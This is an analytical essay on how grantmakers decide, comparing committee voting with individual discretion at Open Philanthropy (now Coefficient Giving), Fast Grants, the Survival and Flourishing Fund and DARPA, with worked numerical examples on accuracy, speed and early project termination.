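Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, tested these rules using unusually complete records from a large American accelerator, which invests in very young companies. The records covered more than 7,000 startups over three years and included over 18,500 scores by individual judges. If the accelerator had screened applicants by their lowest score before interviews, almost half of the companies it eventually chose might not have reached the first interview. Requiring broad agreement still selected better startups on average. Letting one champion decide gave much more variable results and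 may have been better at finding the most successful companies. This is roughly what a hits-based funder would hope for, but the evidence comes from one accelerator and is less certain for the very best companies than for the average.

### When averaging helps, and when it hurts

If reviewers' mistakes are random and independent, averaging their scores cancels out much of the error. The average score from four equally good reviewers has half the typical error of one reviewer's score. If they all make the same mistake, perhaps because they trained in the same laboratory, averaging doesn't correct it.

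Larger committees can also use rules between requiring unanimity and letting any one member approve a grant. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) calculates how many votes a committee should require. With five of the judges from the earlier example and a majority rule, the committee funds 6.8 good projects and 5.2 bad ones. That is more good projects than a single judge funds, and less than a third as many bad ones. If two votes out of five are enough, the committee funds 9.1 good projects and 23.6 bad ones, which is more good projects and fewer bad ones than the two independent champions fund. However, the committee needs 500 readings, compared with 176 for the two champions.

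The possibility of hits still favours a lower threshold for approval. With these five judges, requiring two votes is best when a good grant gains between 8 and 48 times what a bad one loses. A single vote should be enough only when that ratio is above 48. A later paper on the model, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, also finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies are usually less efficient than some other arrangement.

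These calculations assume that the judges are equally well informed, which Karnofsky denies. Suppose five reviewers score a proposal out of ten. Four give it a 4, and one, who knows that the method has just worked in an unpublished experiment, gives it a 9. The average is 5, so the proposal loses to a dull one that everyone scored 6. Averaging helps if the 9 was a mistake, but if it reflected real knowledge, averaging gives too little weight to the one piece of information that mattered, and adding five more uninformed reviewers would reduce that weight further.

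The two-judge example changes in the same way if one judge is an expert. Suppose she approves good projects with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.1, while her colleague is no better than before.

| Who decides | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| The expert alone | 8 | 9 |
| The expert and her colleague, who must agree | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| The expert or her colleague | 9.2 | 25.2 |

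The expert should now decide alone if a good grant gains between 2.25 and 13.5 times what a bad one loses. Above that range, her colleague should still be able to approve projects she has rejected. So Karnofsky's preference for a single well-informed person can be right, but only if that person knows much more than the people around her. If the foundation has mistaken an ordinary judge for an expert, it will fund 6 good projects and 18 bad ones, and may not notice for years.

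The person chosen to decide may be the wrong one. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, concluded that when fewer people control appointments, the quality of appointees varies more over time. A very capable leader makes very good appointments, but the organisation is less protected from a poor leader.

A judge's enthusiasm also isn't good evidence that she knows something others don't. At the accelerator that Fitzgerald and Ray studied, judges who shared a founder's gender, ethnicity or schooling scored the same startup 8 to 11% higher at the first stage than other judges did. Their scores also predicted the startups' performance less well, which suggests that they didn't score these founders higher because they understood them better. The bias appeared mainly when judges worked alone. When they interviewed founders together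 and discussed them before giving individual scores, they paid more attention to things like revenue and user numbers, and they chose better companies.

A foundation can copy the joint interviews without putting grants to a vote. Several grantmakers could question an applicant together and tell the program officer what worries them, but she could make the grant over their objections.

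## How much can a program officer decide alone?

Open Philanthropy never let its program officers decide entirely alone. In 2016, both its president, Cari Tuna, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, had to approve an ordinary grant. Program officers had power mostly through choosing which projects to bring to Tuna and Karnofsky and what to tell them about each one.

### One grant, step by step

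Helen Toner, who managed the grantmaking process, described it in *Our Grantmaking So Far* (2016). Suppose a university researcher wants $600,000 to study how an AI system might hide its goals. Either someone in the field tells the program officer about him, or she looks for someone like him. She then decides whether to pursue the idea. If she isn't interested, the idea goes no further, and probably nobody senior hears of it.

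Toner described two kinds of opportunity that Open Philanthropy found especially attractive. One was a very capable person or group with a reasonable idea and too little money. If the people were strong enough, a program officer didn't need to worry much about the idea, which served mainly as evidence that they could use more funding. The other was a gap in the field. Toner's examples included a grant to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, for the first dedicated round of academic grants in the then-new field of AI safety.

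If the officer likes the researcher's idea, she asks a few questions before either of them spends much time on it: how much he needs, what a smaller or larger sum would buy, who else might fund it, when he needs an answer, and what could go wrong. She writes up what she has learned, or presents it at a meeting, and asks for sign-off to express "strong interest". Her colleagues can refuse at this point. Toner wanted this check to come early so that applicants wouldn't spend weeks arguing for a grant that Open Philanthropy was never going to make.

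With that permission, the officer and the researcher work out the details. Either can still withdraw, and senior staff can raise concerns that change the project. The researcher may send a short proposal, but the officer writes the internal case for the grant. Officers first did this by answering a list of questions, and by 2017 they had a standard template.

At Open Philanthropy in those years, both Tuna and Karnofsky then had to give the write-up final approval. Sometimes another colleague also questioned the case intensively, but had no veto.

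One legal step remained after senior sign-off. Most of the money sat in a donor-advised fund, an account that a charity owns and for which others can only recommend grants. The charity could refuse, but by March 2025 Open Philanthropy had formally recommended more than 3,500 grants to its outside funding partners, and over 99.5% had gone ahead. Grantees cancelled most of the rest. Senior sign-off was therefore the last point at which anyone was likely to stop a grant. The 99.5% figure excludes projects that senior staff rejected or that officers never raised.

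### The 50/40/10 rule

A signature from Tuna or Karnofsky didn't always mean that they agreed with the grant. In March 2017 Toner's post gained a description of the 50/40/10 rule, which applied to an officer's whole portfolio and had three conditions:

- For at least 50% of the officer's grantmaking, Karnofsky and Tuna should understand the case for each grant and be on board with it.
- For at least 90%, including that 50%, they should find it easy to imagine being on board if they knew more.
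- Up to 10% could meet neither condition. Open Philanthropy called these grants "discretionary".

For an officer with $30 million to spend, the rule works out as follows.

| What senior staff think of the grants | Share of portfolio | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| They understand the case and support it | At least 50% | At least $15 million |
| They aren't convinced, but could easily imagine supporting the grants if they knew more | Up to 40% | Up to $12 million |
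| Neither | Up to 10% | Up to $3 million |

The officer could spend up to half of her budget on grants that had not convinced her superiors, but for $12 million of that half she still had to go through the normal process and get their signatures.

Karnofsky gave a slightly different version in June 2017 and described it as an experiment. He wanted "high excitement" about the top half of the portfolio, which is a stricter test than being on board. For the last 10%, he was willing to defer even if he saw no case for a grant, as long as the possible harm was manageable.

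Neither version specifies whether to count money or grants. Suppose the $30 million consists of one $15 million renewal that everybody likes and fifteen $1 million grants that only the officer finds convincing. Senior staff then support half of the portfolio by money, but only one of the sixteen grants. If the rule counts money, an officer can gain a lot of freedom from one large, popular renewal.

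Program officers came closest to deciding alone with discretionary grants, which followed a much shorter approval process with basic checks for risks to Open Philanthropy. Three million dollars would pay for twelve grants the size of the first one to the Stanford students whose project became MATS, but not for a $5 million grant to one organisation, which would require a discretionary officer's portfolio to be at least $50 million. The rule therefore gave an officer the most freedom to make small bets on unproven people. For a large and strange project, she had to persuade her superiors at least partly.

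Tuna had to judge, largely from the officer's description, whether she could "easily imagine" supporting a grant if she knew more. A better-written description could therefore move a project from the $3 million group to the $12 million group without any change to the project.

### How officers would earn trust

Toner expected senior staff to become less involved over time. How closely they examined a grant already depended on the field, the size of the grant and how much they trusted the person who investigated it. She hoped they would eventually only need to check a claim or two, or ask a question to make sure the officer had considered it.

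According to Karnofsky, he and Tuna usually knew far less about a field than a new program officer, but often knew more about philanthropy, such as how to judge whether an organisation could use more money. They learned about the field by asking about whatever seemed odd in a write-up, and they planned to defer more to the officer as they came to understand each other.

Spot checks are a poor way to catch a bad grant but a fairly good way to judge an officer. Suppose one in ten of the claims in her write-ups is wrong. If Karnofsky checks two claims in one write-up, he has only a 19% chance of finding an error. If he does this for 20 grants, he has over a 98% chance of finding at least one error. This fits his view that the questions are mainly a way to judge the officer.

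A weakness of this test is that most grants take years to show results, so an officer earns trust by making arguments that her superiors find sound. Karnofsky's ideal was an officer who decides as he and Tuna would if they had more expertise, context and time. Someone with excellent judgment who disagreed with them about the basics would have earned trust slowly, if at all. Good work on grants that senior staff understand is also only modest evidence of good work on grants they don't understand. Spot checks of write-ups also can't reveal good projects that the officer turned away.

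This kind of trust also disappears when the officer leaves. Cotra writes in *New roles on my team* that Daniel Dewey first led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grantmaking and that Nick Beckstead later ran a small team that included Dewey and Catherine Olsson. All three left for other jobs in 2021, and for a while nobody was in charge. Karnofsky, one of the people who was supposed to question grant investigators, investigated the larger grants himself, including funding for Redwood Research, while Asya Bergal handled the smaller ones.

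### Who approves a grant now

An investigator at Coefficient Giving still writes the case for a grant and submits it to her manager and senior leadership, according to *Grantmaking Process*. But a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient Giving reduced the number of approvals because it wanted decisions to be made closer to the grantmakers who know most about them.

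In 2016 three people, including the program officer, had to agree to a grant, and now two do. The earlier example, in which each judge approves 60% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, gives a rough idea of the effect. Three judges who must all agree fund 2.2 of the 10 good projects and 0.7 of the 90 bad ones. Two judges who must both agree fund 3.6 of each. The real difference is probably smaller, because Tuna and Karnofsky sometimes signed off on grants that hadn't convinced them. Still, a funder that removes a signature should expect to make more good grants and many more bad ones.

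The early check has also become less common. Some of Coefficient Giving's funds regularly skip the "strong interest" stage. Others often skip it for discretionary grants, renewals that aren't much larger than the previous grant, and people who have already sent a proposal through an open call. Coefficient Giving also changed its approval process for the technical safety team's 2025 request for proposals so the team could move faster, and by March 2026 other teams were considering similar changes.

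Certain senior program staff can still recommend discretionary grants from a small pool of money without the standard approval process. It is less clear whether the 50/40/10 rule is still in use. Coefficient Giving's current account of its process doesn't mention the rule, but the organisation still publishes Toner's post, which includes it. In April 2024, the month Karnofsky left, the rule still named him and Tuna, but the current wording refers to "senior staff" instead. The edit suggests that the rule remained in use after he left, though somebody may just have been tidying up an old page. The rule also fits badly with a system in which different managers approve different grants, because it was about what two particular people thought of a whole portfolio.

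The program officer's job has also changed. In 2016 the plan was to have at least one person who knew each field deeply. AI grantmaking now has several teams, all under Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president. One covers technical safety research, and another, led by Luke Muehlhauser, covers governance and policy and gave away more than $140 million in 2025. A capacity-building team recruits and trains people, and Claire Zabel's team works on projects that would matter most if very powerful AI arrives within a few years.

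Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 hiring notice, describes four levels of grantmaker. Senior program associates investigate opportunities and develop ideas for new ones. Associate program officers "own" a sub-area of their team's strategy, program officers own a significant fraction of it, and senior program officers fully own a program area or lead a small team. The share of strategy a grantmaker controls grows with each promotion and is a good guide to how much power they have.

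### Choosing what to investigate

A program officer at Open Philanthropy does not have the formal authority to make grants as she sees fit, but her influence is much closer to the common picture of a trusted expert who decides alone.

Suppose 100 projects in a field could use money, a grantmaker has time to investigate 20 of them, and senior staff reject two of those. The grantmaker has ruled out 80 projects, compared with two for senior staff. Even if senior staff rejected half of the 20, they would rule out only ten. These numbers are invented, but the shortage of staff makes the general pattern realistic. The former AI governance grantmaker who described the job in 2026 regularly saw proposals that might have met the funding standard get rejected or delayed because staff lacked time.

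A grantmaker also controls much of what her superiors know about the remaining 20. Applicants typically don't have to provide anything further at the approval stage, so approvers rely mainly on her write-up and their discussion with her. The former grantmaker said that a grant can look obviously good to someone who has spent months on a topic but not to a chief executive with many other responsibilities. He saw explaining good projects to such people and advocating for them as a big part of the job.

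His remark shows that approval isn't automatic, since nobody needs to advocate for a grant that will pass anyway. But an approver who lacks the time to investigate a project will struggle to tell whether it is strong or just well argued for. An applicant whose grantmaker is shy, overworked or only mildly interested may lose to a weaker project whose grantmaker is a better advocate.

Grantmakers have even more influence in active grantmaking, where they design the project themselves. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Muehlhauser expected most of the staff time his team gained from the 2026 hiring round to go into this work and the strategy behind it. He wanted to see new projects such as a credible scorecard for AI companies, better ways to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, and technology for verifying agreements about AI. Jake Mendel,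 a program officer for technical safety, has written that he spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for instance by pitching research agendas to promising researchers.

By the time a manager sees the write-up for such a project, the grantmaker has chosen the problem, found the founder and probably helped with the plan. The manager can reject the project but can't easily approve an alternative, because nobody has developed one. Open Philanthropy told its staff to be careful about this. It told them to ask whether a grant would let people do what they already wanted to do and, if not, to consider deferring to the grantee's judgment.

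Senior staff can also shape the agenda without rejecting anything. They set the strategy a grantmaker works within, and she soon learns what they like. If she stops proposing projects she expects them to refuse, they will approve nearly everything she proposes, just as they would if they trusted her completely. An outsider couldn't tell from the approval rate alone which was happening. Discretionary money is useful partly because it gives her a reason to pursue projects she expects her superiors to dislike.

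### What the donors won't fund

The funders rank above the senior staff. The staff who recommend grants work mostly for Coefficient Giving LLC. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, Tuna chairs the LLC's four-person board, and the other members are Moskovitz, Berger and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs GiveWell.

In 2024, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several topics within the causes it supported. These topics made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of its giving to any one cause. The foundation stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision, and that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the grantees' work. Its leaders had taken on too much and wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to.

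Berger apologised to the affected grantees. He told outsiders that program staff would face tighter limits, because Open Philanthropy would set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited time and attention. He also named research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration as one new area that his staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund.

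Moskovitz explained some of his reasons in the public discussion that followed. Energy and attention were scarcer for him than money, and he found it hard to keep giving those to work he wasn't sure about. For example, he wasn't convinced that insect welfare deserved attention that could go to chickens, cows or pigs. He had also disagreed with the results of past grants too often to trust others' judgment by default, including Open Philanthropy's. Karnofsky had expected trust to grow as people worked together, but trust between Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy had declined in some areas.

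Only five percent was affected, but that included some topics that most people find strange, where a well-informed officer's judgment should matter most. Her discretionary pool is little help on a subject the donor has ruled out.

The limits have since loosened. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on the moral status of AI systems, and would consider a wider range of grants for right-of-centre AI policy case by case. A grantmaker can also take a project that Good Ventures won't fund to one of Coefficient Giving's other donors, although they supply much less money. The former governance grantmaker found that donors' preferences sometimes kept him from funding work he thought was good. This was not a huge problem for him, but he knew others who had run into it much more often.

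## Does relying on individual judgment make funding faster?

Open Philanthropy shortened the approval process for its technical safety team in 2025 to make grants faster. Speed is a common argument for trusting one person's judgment. A program officer who knows her field can read a proposal on Monday, call the applicant on Tuesday and decide on Wednesday. If four colleagues must agree, she also has to write up the case, find an hour when everyone is free, and answer their questions. Each step may take only an hour or two of work, but the proposal can sit for a week between steps. Unusual projects take the longest to explain, so in theory trusting one person saves the most time on those.

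### Why a few months matter

If an AI safety research group has four months of money left and its funder takes six months to decide, the group runs out two months before it hears the answer, even if the answer is yes. Staff with other job offers will probably leave before then. A new group has a similar problem, because its founder can't hire anyone until the money arrives, and good candidates may not wait.

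Delay also matters more to people who expect rapid progress in AI. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026) that many employees of leading AI companies increasingly expect full automation of AI research and development within a year or two. A six-month wait would use up a quarter of the remaining time if this happens in two years, but only 2.5% if it takes twenty.

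A slower process can still be worthwhile if it chooses better projects. Suppose a project loses 5% of its value for every month it starts late. After five months it has lost about 23%, so a process that takes five months longer has to pick projects about 29% better on average to make up for the delay. The 5% is made up, and people with different views about AI would choose very different numbers.

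### What made Fast Grants fast

Fast Grants, the best-known attempt to speed up science funding, paid for research on COVID-19. Its founders launched it in April 2020, about ten days after they had the idea, and that year they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants. They wrote in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021) that the application form took under 30 minutes and the first round of grants went out within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application.

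The founders of Fast Grants concluded that institutions have too few capable administrators who can spend flexible budgets without a committee's agreement. But Fast Grants itself did not let one person decide. At least three reviewers read every application it funded, and the founders looked for projects that one or two reviewers thought were very much worth funding. This resembles the champion rule that some venture capital firms use.

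The reviewers also worked very quickly. Twenty people, most of them early in their careers, together reviewed more than 6,000 applications, spending perhaps 20 to 40 hours each. Each application therefore got about four to eight minutes of reviewing time in total. They could work this fast partly because the program considered only scientists who ran their own research programs and were already studying COVID-19. Universities had already done much of the vetting by hiring them.

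The founders doubt that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions, though they were judging their own work. They also say they mostly picked obvious bets, and that a 48-hour decision isn't right for every situation. An AI safety funder choosing between unknown founders with untested ideas has a harder job.

Government agencies provide a better test of whether outside review causes the delay. The National Science Foundation (NSF) can make certain small grants on its own staff's judgment, while Congress requires the NIH to seek outside review for most of its funding. IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023) reports that the NSF's staff-only programs usually provide money in less than a month, compared with 9 to 12 months for a typical federal science grant. The NSF's pandemic grantmaking peaked in May 2020 and the NIH's in September. The NSF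 made over 800 pandemic-related grants that year, totaling $140 million, almost all through the staff-only programs.

However, the NIH also ran a program for companies developing COVID-19 tests, which used outside reviewers and took an average of 35 days to fund successful applicants. Its reviewers volunteered 40 hours a week, and staff helped applicants fill in missing information instead of turning them away. IFP thinks this would be hard to repeat in normal times, when reviewers fit the work around their own jobs. Still, much of the delay in ordinary peer review is time when nobody is working on the proposal, and the program shows that a group can be nearly as fast as internal staff if its members start on an application as soon as it arrives.

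### Forty people who can each say yes

In AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has come closer to letting one trusted person decide. Once a year, a group of recommenders evaluates all the applications for its main round. Between rounds, SFF lets "speculators" approve grants individually. In early 2025 it had about 40 speculators, with roughly $20 million in total. A speculator has to tell the others what she has decided but doesn't need their agreement, and an applicant can get a grant approved in as little as a week.

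The main round is much slower. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, applications for the 2026 round closed on 22 April and recommendations were due in the fall, at least five months later. The two processes share a donor and many applicants, so the difference in speed is decent evidence that individual discretion can save months.

A week is the best case, because SFF sets no deadline for speculators, and some wait until the main round's applications have closed so that they can compare all the applicants. Applicants don't save any paperwork either, because they have to complete the full main-round application and also explain why they need money sooner.

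The organisation above the speculators can also block their grants. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, Oliver Habryka, who helped design the fund's process, said the fund had suddenly blocked all speculation grants to advocacy organisations. About 25 groups had expected these grants. Habryka guessed that the decision delayed between $3 million and $10 million. He was planning a rival system at the time, so he had a reason to emphasise the fund's problems. But a group that was counting on a quick grant would have had to wait for the slow round.

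Other funders have tried regranting, which means giving chosen individuals a budget to grant on their own judgment. The Future Fund (2022), which relied on money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX until the exchange collapsed, gave people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and expected to approve whatever they recommended. Manifund, a funding platform, also uses regranters. Unlike a committee with a deadline, which has to give applicants an answer, regranters don't have to look at any proposal. According to *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, applicants may not realise this, and many of Manifund's best regranters seem inactive.

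Funders also often publish the decision times they promise rather than the times they achieve. Lightspeed Grants, a $5 million round that Habryka helped to run, offered some applicants an answer within 14 days and the rest within 30 to 60. It rejected most unsuccessful applicants on time but confirmed the final grants late, apparently because so many people had applied.

### A quick decision at the end of a long queue

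The time from application to decision depends on how many proposals a funder receives, as well as how long each investigation takes. Suppose a program officer can investigate four proposals a month, about one a week. If proposals arrive at random, at an average of three a month, and investigations vary in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average time from application to decision of 1/(4 − 3), or one month. If 3.8 arrive each month, the average is 1/(4 − 3.8), or five months, although each investigation still takes about a week. If five arrive each month, the backlog keeps growing.

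Removing an approver may not reduce the backlog much. If a senior colleague needs an hour to approve a grant but takes a week to get to it, removing her lets each applicant hear a week sooner. But the program officer can't investigate more proposals unless she also spends less time writing up the case for each one. Hiring a second officer doubles the number of investigations the funder can carry out, but doesn't shorten each one.

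Relying on the best-informed person in each field can even make applicants wait longer. Suppose two officers cover separate subjects, each receives 3.8 proposals a month, and their applicants wait five months on average. If either officer could handle any proposal, the average wait would fall to about 2.6 months, because one could take on work while the other was busy. A funder that insists on the right expert for each subject gives up this advantage, and if an expert is ill or leaves, her applicants may have to wait for a replacement.

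Grantmakers sometimes can't find the right expert to consult. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, received 656 applications for a grants program he ran himself. He could decide as quickly as he liked, but he still needed other people's knowledge. In *ACX Grants Results*, he told unsuccessful applicants that he had turned some of them down because he couldn't find anyone qualified to evaluate their projects.

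Fast Grants was limited instead by how many applications it could accept. It received 4,000 serious applications within a week of launching and had to stop taking new ones. UC Riverside's *Fast Grants Submissions have Reopened* (2020) told scientists that July that a second round would make decisions within 14 days but would close once it had enough good applications to use its money well. Fast Grants' *Fast Funding for COVID-19 Science* still promises decisions in under 14 days, but it also says that applications are paused until the program raises more money.

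### Why money waited in 2026

In 2026, Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but too few people to spend it. Until January, its *Request for Proposals* invited people anywhere in the world to suggest AI governance projects, including research and training programs. The governance team was too busy to evaluate every plausible proposal, and it never seriously explored many of its own ideas for new projects. Coefficient Giving closed the call in favour of active grantmaking, though Muehlhauser would rather have had enough people to do both.

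Active grantmaking takes far more staff time per dollar, so closing the call for proposals probably reduced how much money each staff member could grant. That is sensible if the new organisations are much more valuable than the proposals that would have arrived. But someone with a good, ordinary proposal no longer had an open call to apply to, even if Coefficient Giving could have decided on it quickly.

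Alexander, a reader who has sometimes served as a temporary recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted Muehlhauser's claim that money sits unspent because there are too few grantmakers. He named METR and Apollo, which test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, among the groups that could use more money. He argued that if the fund's temporary recommenders can choose good grants in a month or two, Coefficient Giving should be able to do the same, and that if this is too little time to choose well, the fund is doing harm and should stop.

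Muehlhauser answered the next day that even a good group's extra plans can fall below Coefficient Giving's standard. He also had specific information that made him less optimistic about some of the fund's grantees, and he wondered whether people with more time and context would have made the same grants. His main point was that active grantmaking takes much more time and context than responding to applications, which was almost all the fund did, as far as he knew.

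METR already has staff, published work and other funders, so a temporary recommender can learn a lot about it in a month. An organisation that doesn't exist yet has none of these. The fund's quick grants to established groups may be good even if Coefficient Giving needs more people to start new ones.

Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its standard of rigour instead of hiring. Julian Hazell, who had left its governance team earlier that year, replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. A rough comparison with Fast Grants suggests how much faster they might be able to move money. A new grantmaker who moved $30 million to $100 million in a 2,000-hour working year would move $15,000 to $50,000 an hour. Fast Grants reviewers moved roughly $60,000 to $125,000 an hour. But they had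 thousands of applications from established scientists to choose from, and didn't have to find founders or advise grantees.

Trusting individual grantmakers makes each decision faster, but it also slows hiring, which limits how many people can make decisions. More than 1,500 people applied for the jobs, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Yet Coefficient Giving often hires fewer people than it wants in a round, because it won't take anyone below its bar. Muehlhauser explained that managers' time is scarce too. A funder that lets each grantmaker direct tens of millions of dollars has good reason to hire carefully, and Karnofsky had found that he could tell how good people's judgment was only after working with them for a long time.

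Aaron Scher, another commenter, questioned whether more grantmakers were the answer. He argued that if Coefficient Giving has plenty of money but few strong applicants, hiring helps only if active grantmaking works, and that perhaps some existing grantmakers should run projects themselves. He expected active grantmaking to be very hard and had seen no evidence that justified confidence in it. Supporters could cite new organisations that grantmakers helped start, but they would also need to show that the founders wouldn't have started something similar anyway.

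## What does DARPA's program manager model show?

The US military has practised something like active grantmaking since 1958, when President Eisenhower responded to the Soviet satellite Sputnik by creating the agency now called DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency). DARPA helped develop the internet, stealth aircraft and miniature GPS receivers, and people who want funders to trust individual judgment often cite it.

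A DARPA program manager designs a research program and pays companies, universities and laboratories to carry it out. According to DARPA's *Our Research*, the agency had about 100 program managers and roughly 250 programs in 2016, and a program lasted three to five years on average. DARPA received $4.322 billion for the 2026 fiscal year. If the agency still has about 100 program managers, that is about $43 million each, which is within the annual range that Coefficient Giving quotes to new AI grantmakers. But the average DARPA manager spends it on two or three programs, while Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than 200 grants in 2025.

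### From an idea to an approved program

Tyler McQuade, a chemistry professor, joined DARPA as a program manager in 2013 to look for faster ways to discover new molecules. Many managers arrive with an idea they have wanted to pursue for years. They read, visit laboratories and hold workshops to find out what is already possible. They can also ask researchers to describe their current work. DARPA (2016) promises not to share the answers, so researchers reveal things they would normally keep to themselves. Managers can also fund a "seedling", a small project that tests whether an idea deserves a full program.

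For every proposed program, the manager has to answer the *Heilmeier Catechism*, a list of questions that George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, drew up. DARPA's version now has eight questions. The manager has to explain what they are trying to do (with no jargon), how people do it today, what is new about the approach, and who would care if it worked. They also have to describe the risks, the cost, and the midterm and final "exams" that will show whether the program is succeeding.

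The manager presents the program to his technical office and then to an agency-wide Tech Council. The director and deputy director make the final decision, partly to avoid the lowest-common-denominator choices that committees sometimes make by voting. Managers spend months preparing. McQuade said in 2016 that the agency forced them to refine their thinking at every stage, so that their ideas were ready for very close scrutiny by the time they reached the council. He returned as deputy director in August 2025 and now helps make the final decision.

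A program manager is therefore much less independent than DARPA's reputation suggests. The process resembles the one at Open Philanthropy in 2016, when two senior people had to approve each grant. DARPA's is stricter in one way, because a manager has to convince people who aren't experts in his field. Matt Hepburn, a DARPA program manager, said, "We have extraordinary latitude as long as we can defend it." At Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky thought that an expert often couldn't pass on the knowledge behind her best ideas, and under the 50/40/10 rule an officer could make some grants that her superiors found unconvincing.

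DARPA's successes are thus evidence that strange ideas can still get funded after being explained to outsiders, at least when someone has months to prepare the explanation. Nobody can spend that long defending a $250,000 grant to five students. The precedent supports close questioning before a funder commits tens of millions of dollars, but it isn't evidence against letting a grantmaker make small grants without that questioning.

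Managers have more power over what DARPA leaves out. An office director who wants research on a subject has to find a capable manager who is excited about it. If she can't, DARPA doesn't do the work. As at Coefficient Giving, senior staff can refuse a project much more easily than they can create one.

### Contracts, milestones and early endings

Once DARPA approves a program, it publishes a call with specific goals. In 2016, for instance, it asked for a spaceplane booster that could carry more than 900 pounds to orbit ten times in ten days. Government experts review the proposals with help from outside specialists, but DARPA can overrule them. An engineer once claimed his new armour would make military vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs. The experts considered the idea crazy and thought the armour could probably at most double survivability. DARPA funded him anyway, and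 survivability improved tenfold.

DARPA tells this story in an account of its own culture and doesn't say how often the experts were right. The story is still a fair example of why individual discretion is useful, because a funder that followed the reviewers' advice would not have funded the armour.

The program manager sets milestones for the contracts in advance. If a program falls too far behind, DARPA can stop it and pay only for the work already done and a final report. In late 2015, for example, DARPA ended development of the rocket for ALASA, a program to launch small satellites cheaply from an aircraft. The rocket needed a new fuel, which proved dangerously volatile in tests, and commercial companies were meanwhile making ordinary launches cheaper.

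Missing a goal doesn't necessarily hurt a DARPA program manager. The agency twice tested an unmanned glider designed to fly at 20 times the speed of sound, and both flights ended after about nine minutes of a planned 30. DARPA still named the manager responsible, Chris Schulz, its program manager of the year for 2011. Giving awards to people whose projects fell short makes it easier to ask others to take risks.

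Stopping weak projects early can make a hits-based policy considerably cheaper. Suppose a funder has $30 million for three-year projects that cost $1 million a year, and 10% of them will succeed if they run to the end. The funder can pay for ten and expect one success. Now suppose it reviews each project after a year and stops 60% of those that would have failed and 10% of those that would have succeeded. The average project then costs $1.9 million, so the funder can start almost 16 projects with the same money and expect 1.4 successes.

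The gain depends on how well the funder recognises future successes during the review. If it wrongly stops 40% of them, the average falls to 0.98, slightly lower than if it had let every project continue. An exploding fuel is easy to recognise as a problem, but a research group that has spent a year developing a theory of how AI systems form goals may have nothing to show, whether the theory is about to work or never will.

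The best data on ending projects early come from ARPA-E, an agency that the US Department of Energy modelled on DARPA. Its program directors do much the same job as DARPA's program managers and serve renewable three-year terms. The law requires them to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017).

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, used ARPA-E's internal records to study how staff used these powers. Staff changed projects often, especially their timelines, and responded more strongly to poor performance than to strong performance. Cutting struggling projects limits losses, but a funder that depends on rare successes might want its staff to be at least as quick to put more money into projects that are going unusually well.

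Projects that staff shortened or cut produced less research in the short term than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. This could be because staff correctly identified the weaker projects, though the cuts may also have disrupted the work. We also can't tell from short-term results whether any of the cancelled projects would have mattered ten years later. The study supports the modest claim that active managers can reduce a portfolio's risk, but it doesn't show how many hits they lose in the process.

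### Why program managers have to leave

DARPA's *Program Managers* says that program managers typically serve less than five years. Their ID badges show the date they must leave. One office director estimated in 2016 that a quarter of the staff turned over each year, which implies an average stay of about four years. Directors don't stay long either. Stephen Winchell became the 24th director in May 2025, so his 23 predecessors averaged less than three years each.

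DARPA gives several reasons for keeping program managers' terms short. Managers with little time left are in a hurry, and people who want a secure career don't apply. Stefanie Tompkins, then an office director, thought that people became more cautious the longer they stayed in one place, and refined their existing work when they should have started again. New managers also find it easier to cut their predecessors' programs because they have no loyalty to them.

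A less obvious reason is that experienced staff may reject an idea because it failed 15 years ago, although the obstacle has since disappeared. Earlier efforts to hide aircraft from radar had limited success partly because the best shapes were too unstable to fly. NASA's work in the early 1970s on computers that constantly adjust an aircraft's controls removed that obstacle, and DARPA's stealth research could use that work. AI safety may have more cases like this than most fields, because a method that failed on the models of 2022 might work on those of 2026.

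Fixed terms also limit the damage from hiring mistakes. Tompkins said that about 30% of new managers turned out to be "amazing", but that nobody could tell in advance which ones. Karnofsky had the same difficulty with program officers and responded by hiring slowly and extending trust over several years. DARPA takes more chances on people and replaces all of them when their terms end, including those who excel.

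This approach needs a steady supply of good candidates. DARPA can recruit from most of American science and engineering, and a professor can return to a university afterwards. AI safety has far fewer candidates, and Coefficient Giving already struggles to hire enough grantmakers. If it had to replace a quarter of them every year, managers would spend even more time recruiting. A foundation could get some of the benefit by moving experienced grantmakers between subjects every few years.

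### How good is DARPA's record?

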